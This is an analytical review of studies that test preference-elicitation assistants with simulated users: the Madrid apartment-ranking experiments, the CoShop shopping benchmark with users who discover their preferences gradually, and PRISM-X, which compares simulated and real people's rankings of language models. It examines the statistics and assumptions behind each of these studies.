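The second simulator is a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. It receives a persona and descriptions of two flats, and replies with the letter of the flat it chooses, rather than calculating the choice from a list of weights. The four personas are a parent of two young children, a student, a young professional and someone who wants quiet. The student, for example, has a tight budget, accepts a small flat and wants to be near the centre and the metro.

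Eichelbeck and colleagues intended the profiles and personas to represent roughly the same tastes, but some pairs conflict. The noise-averse persona wants to live far from metro stations, while the noise-averse profile prefers to be near one. The family persona likes buildings with more floors, while the family profile slightly dislikes them. Different results from the two simulators could therefore come from differences in tastes as well as in how the users answer.

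Each method was run 100 times with each simulator, 25 times for each profile or persona. In each run the assistant started with its five made-up comparisons, asked 25 questions and then ranked 50 test flats. The flats in the Madrid data were homes for sale in 2018, at an average price of about €396,000, although the paper describes them as rentals and one of the simulated users was a student on a tight budget.

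### What compression changed

The fairest test of compression uses the fixed starting weights throughout. NDCG@10 is the ranking score described earlier, applied only to the first ten flats. The ranges are 95% intervals.

| Simulated users | Flat descriptions | Pairwise accuracy | NDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personas | Original | 0.539 ± 0.014 | 0.622 ± 0.026 |
| Personas | Compressed | 0.605 ± 0.024 | 0.685 ± 0.033 |
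| Profiles | Original | 0.510 ± 0.017 | 0.658 ± 0.037 |
| Profiles | Compressed | 0.556 ± 0.025 | 0.584 ± 0.037 |

A random ranking scored 0.492 on pairwise accuracy and 0.489 on NDCG@10, so none of these assistants learned the full ranking well. With profile users, the assistant using the original descriptions ordered pairs barely better than chance, but its top ten flats were much better than a random ten. It had found some good flats and learned little about the rest. For these users, compression improved the overall ranking but made the top ten worse.

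The paper's headline result is that compression improves accuracy by 12%, which is the rise in pairwise accuracy from 0.539 to 0.605 with personas. NDCG@10 is more relevant for someone who will view only a handful of flats, and on that score the benefit of compression depends on the simulator.

### How firm the disagreement is

Compression raised NDCG@10 by 0.063 with personas and lowered it by 0.074 with profiles. If all the runs are independent, the 95% interval for the difference between these effects is 0.070 to 0.204, so the disagreement is unlikely to be due to chance.

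But the 100 persona runs contain only four personas, and Eichelbeck and colleagues report only the average over all four. If the effect of compression varied between personas with a standard deviation of 0.06, the 95% interval for the average effect would be about ±0.10, and a gain of 0.063 would be compatible with no effect. The profile users vary more because of the offsets, but they too come from only four starting points.

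In the same paper, the researchers also had a different language model, gpt-oss-120b, play the same personas, and separately repeated the tests on about 1,500 rental flats in Munich. The table shows the change compression produced in each case, with intervals that again treat the runs as independent.

| City | Simulated users | Change in pairwise accuracy | Change in NDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madrid | Personas, Gemini | +0.066 (0.038 to 0.094) | +0.063 (0.021 to 0.105) |
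| Madrid | Personas, gpt-oss-120b | +0.061 (0.029 to 0.093) | −0.035 (−0.088 to 0.018) |
| Madrid | Profiles | +0.046 (0.016 to 0.076) | −0.074 (−0.126 to −0.022) |
| Munich | Personas | −0.052 (−0.273 to 0.169) | −0.105 (−0.327 to 0.117) |
| Munich | Profiles | +0.094 (0.067 to 0.121) | +0.011 (−0.028 to 0.050) |

Pairwise accuracy rose in every case except the Munich personas, where the interval is too wide to support any conclusion. The gain in overall order therefore does not depend on the choice of simulator. The gain at the top of the list appeared only with Gemini's personas in Madrid, and it disappeared when another language model replaced Gemini. In Munich the profiles showed no loss, so the results don't support a general claim that personas favour compression and profiles count against it. It remains unclear whether compression helps a renter find a good flat.

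### Starting weights that resemble the test users

With profile users and the original descriptions, the assistant's pairwise accuracy rose quickly at first and then fell steadily until the last question. Eichelbeck and colleagues attribute the fall to the assistant concentrating too early on one region of the 12-feature space. They think the early success was probably due to overlap between the fixed starting weights and the profiles.

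The published weights allow an estimate of this overlap. The starting weights favour low prices (−0.30), large floor areas (+0.20), newer buildings and short distances to the centre and the metro (−0.10 each). If the features were unrelated and equally spread out, these weights alone would order 84% of apartment pairs correctly for the basic budget-conscious profile, 76% for the family, 62% for the commuter and 56% for the noise-averse profile. The random offsets would lower the average across the four profiles from about 70% to about 60%.

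That is still higher than the 51% the assistant reached on the original descriptions after 25 questions. The estimate is rough because price and floor area are clearly related, but it suggests an assistant might have done better by asking nothing and ranking flats by its starting weights. The paper does not report such a baseline.

Some overlap is legitimate, because most renters do prefer to pay less. An assistant that starts from this assumption will have an advantage with people too, as the untrained language models did in the flight study. But the researchers wrote both the starting weights and the test users, so the size of the advantage here reflects their own idea of a typical renter. They make a similar point about the personas, saying that low prices probably suit all four and that they do not expect the fixed weights to fit a larger population as well. An evaluator could avoid this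 problem by estimating the starting weights from one group of renters and drawing the test users from another.

In the tests, the language model read the persona's description instead of conducting the interview, and used it to rank the features and set limits such as a maximum price. The same description determined the simulated user's answers, so the overlap is more direct at this step. A real renter would reveal less in five questions, and might say things that their later choices contradict.

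Even with this advantage, the interview version was hardly more accurate than the fixed weights. Its pairwise accuracy was 0.613, compared with 0.605, and the interval for the difference runs from −0.026 to 0.042. The 25% improvement in the paper's abstract is relative to a version in which the language model set the weights directly. That version scored 0.488, no better than guessing.

The way the assistant uses the ranking may explain why it gained so little. It adapts a method from Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), who in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* also had a language model rank features by importance. For a feature with rank r, where 1 is the most important, the assistant draws a random weight:

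weight ~ normal distribution with mean 0 and variance (variance of the feature / largest variance of any feature) × 1/r

Important features tend to get large weights, but the mean of zero makes either sign equally likely. If a renter cares most about price, the draw is as likely to favour expensive flats as cheap ones. This does no harm in the original method, because Handa and colleagues keep many draws and use the person's answers to select among them. Eichelbeck and colleagues' published procedure uses a single draw to answer all five starting comparisons, so those answers would be right only half the time on average. The limits do have the right direction, and may account for part of what the interview version achieved.

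### Finding a persona's true ranking

For a profile user, the evaluator can calculate the correct ranking of the 50 test flats from the weights. A persona has no weights, so its ranking has to come from its answers. Eichelbeck and colleagues do not explain how they obtained it. They could have asked the persona about all 1,225 pairs and ranked the flats by how often it chose each one.

The method matters because, as the researchers acknowledge, the language model's answers are not fully consistent even at settings that reduce randomness. A persona may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so no ranking fits all three answers. Inconsistency also lowers the highest score an assistant can reach. Suppose each answer matches the persona's usual preference 80% of the time, and the evaluator scores the assistant against single answers. An assistant that always predicted the persona's usual preference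 would then score 0.80. The compressed assistant's 0.605 would be 35% of the way from guessing to that maximum, compared with 21% of the way to a perfect score. Counting wins over many pairs would average out some of the errors and raise the maximum.

NDCG also requires a gain for each flat. The evaluator can use the calculated utility for profile users, but has to construct a gain for personas, for instance from the number of wins. The two simulators may therefore have produced NDCG scores on different scales, so the direction of a change is safer to compare between them than its size. Repeating a sample of questions with the two flats in reverse order would at least show how consistent each persona is.

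### What four types can stand for

Eichelbeck and colleagues based their profiles and personas on two American surveys of where people want to live, and asked property experts to confirm that the types were relevant. The groups in the surveys had more mixed preferences than the personas. Walker and Li (2006), in *Latent lifestyle preferences and household location decisions*, analysed the choices of 507 people in Portland, Oregon, among hypothetical homes. One of their three groups, about 30% of respondents, wanted a short commute by public transport but also a large plot, a detached house and no shops nearby, a combination that none of the four personas has.

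Age, income and family structure only weakly predicted which group a respondent belonged to, which is a problem for personas built on labels such as "student" or "head of a family". The number of groups was also partly a matter of judgement. One statistical criterion favoured two groups and another favoured four, but Walker and Li chose three because that result was the easiest to interpret.

The other survey, *Heterogeneous Residential Preferences among Millennials and Members of Generation X in California* by Lee, Circella and colleagues (2019), covered 729 commuters and also found three groups, which made up 53%, 32% and 15% of the sample. Only the largest resembled the popular image of young adults who want city life. The apartment test weights its four types equally, but if compression helps some types and harms others, its average effect on real renters depends on how common each type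 is.

Four personas may also provide less variety than their descriptions suggest. *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (2026) found that, when judging designs, detailed personas produced much the same preferences as a persona with no features. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) cites evidence that language models exaggerate stereotypes and understate how much people differ.

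Eichelbeck and colleagues recognise much of this. They describe their personas as "a limited number of stereotypical users" and warn that tuning an assistant to such users could make it serve stereotypes instead of people's needs. They leave tests with people to future work. They justify using personas with the article-recommendation results of Li, Tamkin and colleagues, whose study did not include housing.

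Researchers could test the method on people without asking anyone to rank 50 flats. Handa and colleagues recruited about 40 people for each version of their assistant, had them answer questions for five minutes, and then had them choose between the articles in 15 new pairs. They scored the assistant on how well it predicted those choices. The same design would work for flats. Asking participants to pick a favourite from a short list as well would test whether compression improves the part of the ranking that renters use.

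## CoShop: users who do not yet know what they want

The simulated renters, travellers and personas described so far all start with a complete set of preferences. They may answer wrongly, but a right answer exists before the assistant asks. Many psychologists doubt that this is true of people. A renter who has never thought about balconies may not yet have a preference about them for a question to reveal.

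### The evidence for constructed preferences

In a 1991 article, "Value elicitation: is there anything in there?", Baruch Fischhoff questioned whether people have existing values to elicit. Bettman, Luce and Payne (1998) applied this doubt to shopping in *Constructive Consumer Choice Processes*. They argue that because people can process only so much information, they often have no well-defined preferences and construct them in whatever way suits the task.

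Some of the evidence comes from preference reversals, in which two equivalent ways of asking give opposite answers. In a 1971 experiment, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets with similar average winnings. For example, one bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and the other a 33% chance of winning $16, with a small loss otherwise. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher selling price on the riskier one, which nobody with a fixed utility for each bet would do. In *The construction of preference*, Slovic (1995) asks in what sense preferences exist if the method of asking changes the order of the options.

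The other options on a list can also change a choice. In a 1992 experiment by Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky, people split evenly between a $170 camera and a $240 one. When the list also included a $470 camera, 57% chose the $240 model and 22% the $170 one. A preference vector gives each camera a utility that doesn't depend on the rest of the list, so it can't explain why the $240 camera gained on the $170 one. If people choose like this, an assistant that shows examples may change the preferences it is trying to measure.

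Simonson himself later argued that researchers had taken the idea too far. According to *The Synthesis of Preference*, a commentary on his argument, he thought they often used less realistic methods that made such effects likely, and that lasting preferences are common and important. Research Live's *Why do I like pillows?* gives everyday examples of these, such as a liking for action films or for facing forwards on a train. Simonson also believes people have stable preferences they are not conscious of. A reply to him, *Preference construction and preference stability* (2008), argues that construction and stability are compatible. For instance, a renter can construct a preference for a short commute afresh each time they are asked and still give the same answer.

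An evaluator therefore needs simulated users who can state some preferences immediately and need help with others. Carenini and Poole raised the issue for artificial intelligence more than twenty years ago in *Constructed Preferences and Value-focused Thinking*, but simulated users who already know all their preferences remain common. For example, in *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025) give a simulated film viewer a full profile to answer from. If the profile doesn't cover a question, the viewer says "I don't know", which the researchers take to mean that the viewer has no specific preference.

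### A user who knows part of the answer

Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin dropped this assumption in CoShop, a benchmark for shopping assistants that they released in June 2026. Its user model, CoPref, gives each simulated user a target item, such as a particular dress, and treats the features of that item as the user's full preferences. The user starts aware of only a few of these preferences and discovers others during the conversation.

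How a user discovers a preference depends on the type of feature. The user can answer a direct question about a "search" feature, but needs an example item for an "experience" feature and an explanation for a "credence" feature. The terms come from economics, where they describe how easily a buyer can judge a product's quality.

CoShop assigns the types from the records of real customers. For each feature of the target, it compares how common that value is in the catalogue with how often the customer has chosen it:

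score = log2(share of the catalogue with this value / share of the customer's past choices with it)

A feature is a search feature if its score is below −1, an experience feature if its score is from −1 to 1, and a credence feature if its score is higher. Suppose the target product is black, as is 20% of the catalogue. If 50% of the customer's past purchases were black, the score is −1.3 and the user can name the colour when asked. If 30% were black, the score is −0.6 and the user needs an example. If 5% were black, the score is 2 and the user needs an explanation.

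This rule produces some odd users. A value shared by at least half of the catalogue can never count as a search feature, because the customer would need to have chosen it more than 100% of the time. In the film test, 97 of the 100 users have to see an example before they know whether they want a black-and-white film. All 100 clothing shoppers need an explanation before they know whether they want vegan clothes, and all 100 readers need one before they can ask for a particular author. Real people could answer many of these questions immediately, so CoShop's users probably know less about what they want than real people do.

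### One shopper, two assistants

CoShop's developers published a conversation between GPT-5.2 and a shopper whose target is a black cotton dress with a collar. At the start, the shopper knows only that it wants an A-line dress with no hood and no pockets. GPT-5.2 opens with eight numbered questions, several of which cover more than one feature. Three of the features show how the types differ:

| Feature | Type | Shopper's reply to the question | How the preference emerged |
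|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | Search | Leaning towards black | From the question itself |
| Price | Experience | Not sure yet | After GPT-5.2 showed dresses with prices: at most $40 |
| Fabric | Credence | Asks for an explanation | After an explanation that mentioned cotton: cotton |

GPT-5.2 asked all 20 of its allowed questions before it showed any dresses. It then showed six, which revealed six more preferences, including a collar and a gathered waist. It searched again using these preferences and found the target. This conversation lasted ten turns, twice the benchmark's usual limit. With the usual five, it would have ended before GPT-5.2 showed any dresses.

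Claude Sonnet 4.6 did worse with the same shopper. It asked a few questions, explained the fabrics when asked, and ended the conversation without showing anything. Its closing summary listed "no strong preference" for budget, although the shopper had said only that it wasn't sure yet.

The simulator is partly responsible for such mistakes. Its instructions are to reply "I don't know yet" or "I'm open to anything" when the shopper is not yet aware of a preference. It told GPT-5.2 that it was open to any neckline, although its target has a collar. A person who said that would usually mean that the neckline doesn't matter. An assistant that takes this reply at face value will score badly on CoShop but might serve real shoppers well.

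### How five models scored

The full benchmark covers clothes, films and books, with 100 users for each and catalogues of about 27,000 to 39,000 items. The assistant has five turns with the user, in which it can ask 20 questions and show ten items. It then searches the catalogue, recommends five items and describes them. The user picks one based on those descriptions and the preferences it has discovered. The assistant succeeds only if the user picks the target.

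The developers also ran two easier versions. In one, the assistant received every preference at the start. In the other, the user still revealed preferences in conversation but could answer a question about any feature. The table shows the average success rate across the three domains.

| Model | All preferences given | Any question answerable | CoPref users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94% | 51% | 28% |
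| gpt-oss-120b | 74% | 30% | 19% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63% | 57% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 40% | 65% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35% | 33% | 16% |

The best result in any single domain with CoPref users was GPT-5.2's 56% on clothes. The developers conclude that the assistants can find items but fail to help users work out what they want. Sonnet's results support this well, because it almost always found the target when it had all the preferences. The other models' results are harder to interpret. Haiku ran out of room for text in 96 of 100 runs on both films and books when it had all the preferences, and GPT-4.1 mini often kept searching without giving an answer. Even with all the preferences, GPT-5.2 found only 31% of the films.

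Making the users less knowledgeable roughly halved the scores but changed the models' ranking much less. GPT-4.1 mini came first on average with both kinds of conversational user, and Sonnet and GPT-5.2 took the next two places. The ranking changed more within individual domains. On books, GPT-5.2 scored 56% and ranked second when users could answer any question, but scored 6% and ranked fourth with CoPref users.

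The differences between domains are less certain. In the main test, GPT-4.1 mini succeeded with 46% of film users and 20% of book users. In a separate check with ten turns and 50 users per domain, it succeeded with 26% of film users and 49% of book users. The extra turns could explain the higher rate for books but not the lower rate for films.

### Why knowledgeable users favour constant questioning

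If a simulated user can answer every question, almost any new question produces useful information. The user never tires, so the assistant has no reason to stop asking or to consider whether an example would work better. Tuning an assistant on such users would produce one that sends long lists of questions.

With CoPref users, questions soon stop being useful. The average clothing shopper has about 37 preferences, but only six are search features. The shopper already knows about four of those at the start, so direct questions can reveal only about two more. The corresponding figures are seven for films and four for books.

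The models did not adapt to this, although their instructions described the three situations a user might be in. GPT-5.2 ended 37% of its conversations after two turns, and a fifth of its questions asked users to confirm something they had already said. In one conversation about films, 14 of its 20 questions did this. The models showed examples but often described them poorly. In 35% of GPT-4.1 mini's conversations, the user asked for more detail about an item and learned nothing new. Haiku showed items that did not exist in 47% of its conversations. None of the models offered explanations unprompted.

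To test whether better examples would help, the developers replaced GPT-4.1 mini's descriptions of items with complete lists of their features. Users then discovered 61% of their preferences, up from 44%, and the success rate rose from 36% to 46%. Much of this gain follows from how the simulated user is designed, because it takes in the features that a description mentions. A person reading dozens of details about each of ten dresses would miss many of them.

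### Checking that the simulator follows its rules

Even a well-designed user model can fail if the program that runs it makes mistakes. In CoShop, a language model reads each message from the assistant, decides which features its questions concern, and judges whether the items the assistant shows match the user's preferences. The developers compared 50 decisions of each kind with human labels. The simulator agreed with the labels on 74% of the questions (95% interval 60% to 84%) and 94% of the item judgements (84% to 98%). The intervals are wide because the samples are small.

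When the simulator misjudged a question, it usually missed a relevant feature. The published rates imply that human annotators found a relevant feature in 34 of the 50 questions, and that the simulator found none in 11 of those. The simulated user then claims not to know the answer to a question it could have answered. This happened in the conversation about the dress, where the neckline was a search feature and the shopper should have asked for a collar as soon as GPT-5.2 raised the subject.

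These errors make questions look less useful than they would be under the user model. They probably don't explain the whole drop between the last two columns of the table, because the simulator had to interpret questions in both versions. To rule them out, the developers also tested a version in which assistants had to name the relevant feature. GPT-4.1 mini's success rate fell from 36% to 6%. The developers take this as a sign that the simulator's errors are not the main cause of failure. But this version replaced those errors with new ones, because the models often got the feature names wrong.

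The published results suggest two further lapses. The simulator is supposed to reveal at most five features per turn, but the six dresses revealed six. GPT-4.1 mini's film users ended up knowing 40% of their preferences, or about 35 features, although they should have known at most 27 after five turns. The shopper also seems to have contradicted itself. It rejected one dress partly for being stretchy, then told GPT-5.2 that it would like some stretch in the target dress, which has none. Checking each decision separately can miss such a contradiction, so an evaluator should also read whole conversations.

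### What 25 people needed help with

The developers also tested the idea behind CoPref on people. They asked 25 volunteers, recruited by word of mouth and mostly under 30, to imagine shopping for a sweater. For each of ten features, such as neckline and material, participants could state a preference, say they didn't care, or ask for examples or an explanation.

None of the 25 participants could answer all ten questions unaided. They stated a preference 85% of the time after asking for examples and 75% of the time after asking for an explanation. This is good evidence that shoppers often lack an answer and that a little help can produce one. It counts against using simulated users who can answer everything, even though the sample was small and the form may have encouraged requests for help by offering it with every question.

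The study gives less support to the details of the model. Participants received only the kind of help they requested, so the study doesn't show that an explanation would have failed where an example worked. They also bought nothing, so it doesn't show whether they would have acted on their new preferences. CoShop uses purchase records, not the participants' answers, to determine which features simulated shoppers need help with, so the study doesn't confirm that real shoppers need help with as many.

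### Four simplifying assumptions

CoPref assumes that the user has one fixed target. For clothes, this is the customer's latest purchase, and for books it is a recently read book, whether or not the reader liked it. An assistant fails the test if it finds a different item, even one the customer would have liked better.

The simulator also turns the target's features into requirements. In the dress example, the target cost $34, which the simulator rounded up to a limit of $40. The simulated shopper therefore objected to a $51 dress, although this customer's purchases had cost $49 on average. The model has no weights for trading one feature against another, so it cannot represent a shopper who might pay $11 over the limit for a collar.

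A similarity score gives partial credit for choosing an item close to the single target. On clothes, the items that GPT-5.2's users chose averaged 92 out of 100, compared with 68 for a random result from a search on the user's opening request. Even the users who missed the target must have averaged more than 80. On books, the items that Haiku's users chose scored 74, slightly below the 76 for a random result, so near misses alone do not explain its low success rate there.

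In CoPref, a single action of the right kind is also assumed to reveal a preference completely. None of the first six dresses had a collar, yet showing them was enough to reveal the simulated shopper's preference for one. A person shown round and V-shaped necklines might say only that they didn't like them. The simulated reaction gives the assistant the exact term to search for, which makes examples look more useful than they would be with people. Like the missed questions, this favours assistants that show examples over those that ask.

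The model also assumes that users remember each preference they discover until the final choice. *The Transience of Constructed Preferences* (Simon, Krawczyk et al., 2008) studied how stable such preferences are, and its title suggests that they tend to fade. Fading would matter little in a five-turn conversation about a dress, but more in a search for a flat that lasts several weeks.

Finally, CoPref users never change their minds. The assistant can only uncover features that the evaluator has already listed, whatever it asks or shows and in whatever order. People in the betting and camera experiments, by contrast, gave different answers depending on how they were asked or what other options were on the list. CoPref is therefore closer to Simonson's idea that people have stable preferences they are not conscious of than to the stronger claim that people create preferences as they choose.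 It can test whether an assistant helps users discover what they want, but not whether the assistant has steered them towards something else.

CoShop has not been tested with human shoppers, so it is unknown whether the assistants that do well on it also help people more. A related project, *DiscoverLLM* (2026), provides some encouraging evidence. It trained assistants on simulated users who discover their preferences gradually, and according to CoShop's developers, this training made real users more satisfied. But *DiscoverLLM* arranges preferences in a hierarchy and does not distinguish features that need a question from those that need an example or an explanation, so its success does not confirm that part of CoPref.

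## PRISM-X: whether simulated users prefer what real people prefer

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave each simulated user a real person to imitate and checked whether the two ranked the same four language models similarly. The simulated users came close to the real users' average preferences but predicted individuals' rankings poorly.

The PRISM dataset records how 1,500 people from 75 countries rated answers from language models in 2023. The participants also described themselves and how they wanted an AI model to behave. Two years later, 530 of them returned to compare four models without knowing which was which.

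| Model | What set it apart | Chance that a person ranks it first |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised | Llama trained further on PRISM ratings, with a component fitted to the participant's own ratings | 31% |
| Pooled | Llama trained further on all participants' ratings together | 30% |
| Generic | Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, unchanged | 22% |
| Prompted | Llama with a description of the participant in its instructions | 17% |

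Each participant talked to all four models side by side for at least two minutes and then ranked them. They did this four times, once each on a subject of their choice, their values, something controversial and their emotional wellbeing.

GPT-4o simulated the personas, as Gemini did in the apartment test. Its prompt contained the participant's demographic details, their description of their values and their statement of how an AI model should behave, but not the ratings they had given in 2023. The profiles were two years old, but 92% of participants agreed that their statement still reflected what they wanted.

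The simulator ranked the four models in two conditions. In the judging condition, it did so after reading the person's own conversations with them. In the conversation condition, it did so after talking to the models itself, with the same instruction about the subject and for the same number of turns as the person. Judging is easier because the simulator sees exactly what the person reacted to. But it requires a person to have already held the conversations, so only the conversation condition resembles an ordinary test with simulated users.

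A simulator's rankings could support three claims: what one person prefers, what a population prefers on average, and which of two systems is better. Suppose 60 out of 100 people prefer assistant A to assistant B, and a simulator of those people chooses A 90 times. The simulator correctly shows that A is ahead, but it overstates A's share by 30 points. If its ten choices of B are unrelated to who prefers B, it is right about 58 of the 100 people, fewer than if it had chosen A every time.

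### What one person prefers

Kirk and colleagues compared the rankings on 1,855 trials from 497 participants, excluding trials in which a model failed to produce an answer for the participant. The table adds a baseline that uses the population's order for every participant: personalised, pooled, generic, prompted. It is calculated from the study's estimates of how often people rank each model above each of the others.

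| Source of the ranking | Mean Kendall's tau | Right favourite |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0 | 25% |
| Simulator, conversation condition | 0.11 | 32.3% |
| The population's order every time | about 0.18 | about 31% |
| Simulator, judging condition | 0.22 | 40.1% |
| The person's own ratings | 0.57 | 68.8% |

Both conditions beat chance, but the simulator that held its own conversations did no better at naming a person's favourite than always choosing the most popular model would have, and it did worse on the full order. Its choices still contained some information about the individual, because choices unrelated to the person would have matched only about 26% of the time. The judging simulator was clearly better at finding the favourite, though its tau was only slightly above that of the fixed order. Every condition included the profile, so the study can't show how much of this came from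 knowing the person and how much from recognising a good conversation.

One source of error was the order in which the simulator read the conversations. Kirk and colleagues randomised the order, so an unbiased judge would choose each position as best 25% of the time. People came close, choosing the first position 24.1% of the time and the last 28.6%. The judging simulator chose the first position in 33.8% of trials and the last in 15.0%. In the conversation condition the figures were 44.9% and 7.2%, even though the simulator was told to ignore the order. An evaluator could reduce this error by having the simulator rank the same conversations in several orders and averaging the results.

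GPT-4o is an old model, and Kirk and colleagues say that their results describe a common but fairly simple way of simulating people. However, using a newer model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *How Well Can LLMs Simulate Real Learner Evaluations of Educational Feedback?* (2026) tested several models, including Gemini 3.5 Flash, on predicting the ratings that individual learners gave to feedback. Without examples in the prompt, the correlation between predicted and actual ratings was around 0.1 for many models. Adding example ratings raised the correlation for every model, but the highest was 0.479. The PRISM-X simulator might therefore have done better if it had been given the person's earlier ratings.

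### People's own consistency as the ceiling

A tau of 1 would be an unfair target because people don't reproduce their own judgements exactly. Just after ranking the four models, participants rated each one from 0 to 100. Kirk and colleagues turned these ratings into a second ranking and compared it with the first, which gave the tau of 0.57 and the 68.8% agreement on the favourite. A simulator that reached these figures would predict a person's ranking as well as that person's own ratings do. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) similarly argues that a language model's self-contradictions should be judged against those of the people it replaces.

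On tau, the judging simulator scored 39% of the way from chance to this ceiling, and on the favourite it scored 34% of the way. The conversation simulator scored 19% and 17% of the way, respectively.

The ceiling is a benchmark that a simulator could in principle exceed. Suppose a person has a stable preference, and the ranking and the ratings each differ from it through independent errors, equally often for every pair of models. A tau of 0.57 between the two reports means that they agree on 78.5% of pairs. Each report must then match the stable preference on about 88% of pairs, since 0.88² + 0.12² is roughly 0.785. A simulator that reproduced the stable preference exactly would score about 0.75 (the square root of 0.57) against the ranking.

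Other considerations suggest a lower ceiling. Participants still remembered their ranking when they gave the ratings, which might have matched it less closely a week later. For the conversation condition, the fair comparison would be with the same person ranking the models after four new conversations, which the study did not test. However, differences in topic are probably not the main reason for the low score, because the simulator's accuracy hardly changed in a further condition where it began with the person's actual opening message.

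The right ceiling also depends on the claim. *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026) compares a language-model judge with experts on interface design, and uses the experts' agreement with one another as the ceiling. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the experts agreed with one another at 0.724 and the judge agreed with them at 0.48, about two thirds of the ceiling. This ceiling is reasonable when the experts are trying to answer the same question, but it would be wrong for PRISM-X because two people can prefer different models without either being mistaken.

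### What a population prefers on average

At group level, the PRISM-X simulators looked much better. Kirk and colleagues used the rankings to estimate each model's chance of coming first, separately for people and for simulators. The two sets of estimates correlated at 0.99 in the judging condition and 0.98 in the conversation condition. A correlation across only four models is weak evidence, but the estimates also typically differed by about one percentage point.

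Averaging helps because some errors cancel. The preference for the first position did not favour any model, since each appeared there equally often. But such errors also pull every model's share towards 25%, and the simulators' shares stayed close to people's, so the simulators' general preferences must have been at least about as strong as people's.

One of those preferences was for longer answers. Every 100 extra characters in a model's answers raised the odds that people would rank it best by 15%, and the effect was similar for the simulators. The two models with further training also wrote the most. Their first answers averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the generic model and 262 for the prompted one. Ranking the models by answer length alone would therefore have put the two trained models first and the prompted model last. This makes the close match at group level weak evidence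 that the simulators represented these particular people, and the match might not hold for models that write equally long answers.

Adding more simulated people does not help when a simulator's errors all point the same way. *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* shows this for visual designs. It uses 29 tests that organisations had run on a commercial research platform. The tests had 2,073 participants and contained 78 separate choices between versions of things such as app screens and illustrations. GPT-4.1 received the same images and a summary of the audience's members, and produced answers for the whole audience.

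The most popular design was the same for the model and for people in 53% of the choices, and the distribution of votes differed significantly in 44%. The model's votes were also spread more evenly across the designs, averaging 0.93 on a measure of evenness, compared with 0.86 for people's votes. With two designs, those values correspond to splits of about 65 to 35 and 72 to 28.

Simulating each participant separately gave a more confident but less accurate result than asking the model about the whole audience at once, and the individual errors did not cancel out. The simulated individuals tended to choose the same design, with an average spread of 0.28, equivalent to a split of about 95 to 5. Their votes differed significantly from people's in 91% of the choices.

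A newer model, GPT-5.2, picked the most popular design in 65% of the choices. The researchers conclude that it was no real improvement, but 78 choices are too few to rule out a gain of 12 points. They also did not estimate how often a second group of people would have had the same favourite, the population equivalent of the self-consistency ceiling. Each test had about 71 participants, and if the true split between two designs were 55 to 45, two groups of that size would agree on the favourite only about 68% of the time. However, the average spread in people's choices suggests that many tests had a clearer favourite than that, so sampling error is unlikely to explain most of the model's failures.

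### Which of two systems is better

Choosing the more popular of two systems is easier than estimating exactly how popular each is, but a simulator can still choose wrongly. In PRISM-X, the judging simulator ranked the personalised and pooled models in the opposite order from people. People ranked the personalised model higher only about 51% of the time, so neither this reversal nor the correct order in the conversation condition means much. Still, the simulators couldn't be used to determine whether fitting a model to the individual adds anything, which was one of the study's main questions.

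The simulator that started from people's own opening messages ranked the prompted model above the generic one, although people preferred the generic model by about 57% to 43%. This mistake was more serious, because a developer who relied on the simulator would have adopted a method that made the product worse.

Noise also makes a real difference harder to detect. Suppose 60% of people prefer A, and a simulator predicts each person's preference correctly 60% of the time, whichever option they prefer. It will choose A for 52% of them (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). A is still ahead, but the evaluator needs about 2,400 simulated people to distinguish 52% from an even split, compared with about 100 if the simulator made no mistakes.

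Benomar, Łajewska and colleagues at Amazon (2026) got better results on comparisons of this kind in *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation*. In an A/B test, a company shows two versions of a page or advertisement to different groups of customers and measures which does better. The researchers created 935 personas from anonymised shopping records. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played each persona and rated both versions from 1 to 10, and the version with the higher average was the predicted winner.

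The prediction was right in 15 of 20 tests that measured clicks and 16 of 20 that measured subscriptions, or 75% and 80%. The 95% interval for all 40 tests together is about 62% to 89%. Personas based on shopping behaviour did better than personas with demographic details alone, which were right in 65% of the click tests and 30% of the subscription tests. In the design study, by contrast, detailed personas made no difference.

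These figures probably overstate how well the method would work on a new test. The researchers began with more than 90 tests and excluded those with unclear outcomes, though they found the simulation least reliable when the true difference was close to zero. They also chose the side-by-side rating format because it did best on the same 40 tests. When each persona saw only one version at a time, accuracy was between 40% and 45%. With Claude Opus instead of Sonnet, the chosen format was right in only 60% of the tests.

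Benomar and colleagues suggest using the simulation to filter out weak ideas before testing the rest on customers. Their results support this use better than replacing customers altogether. Nobody checked a persona's ratings against the choices of the shopper it came from, so the results don't show whether individual personas are accurate. Clicks may also differ from stated preferences. In PRISM-X, participants turned first to, or engaged most with, the model they had ranked or rated highest in only about 30% to 39% of cases.

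A high agreement score can also come from a test that leaves out the simulated user. *Interactive Visual Gym* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of simulated tasks, such as cooking a burger, in which an assistant watches and gives advice. Two language models score each piece of advice on qualities such as factual accuracy and usefulness. To validate these scores, 45 people played the cooking game with three anonymous assistants and ranked them after each of three rounds. Participants preferred the assistant with the higher average score in 78.5% of comparisons, which corresponds to a tau of 0.57.

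The scores in that comparison came from the participants' own games, so the result supports the scoring method, much as the judging condition in PRISM-X tests a judge. It doesn't show that simulated cooks would have led to the same ranking of assistants. The higher agreement also doesn't necessarily mean that these judges were better than GPT-4o. Agreement may have been higher because the researchers combined each person's rankings over three rounds and left out ties, or because advice on how to cook a burger can be plainly wrong in a way that a conversation about someone's values usually can't.

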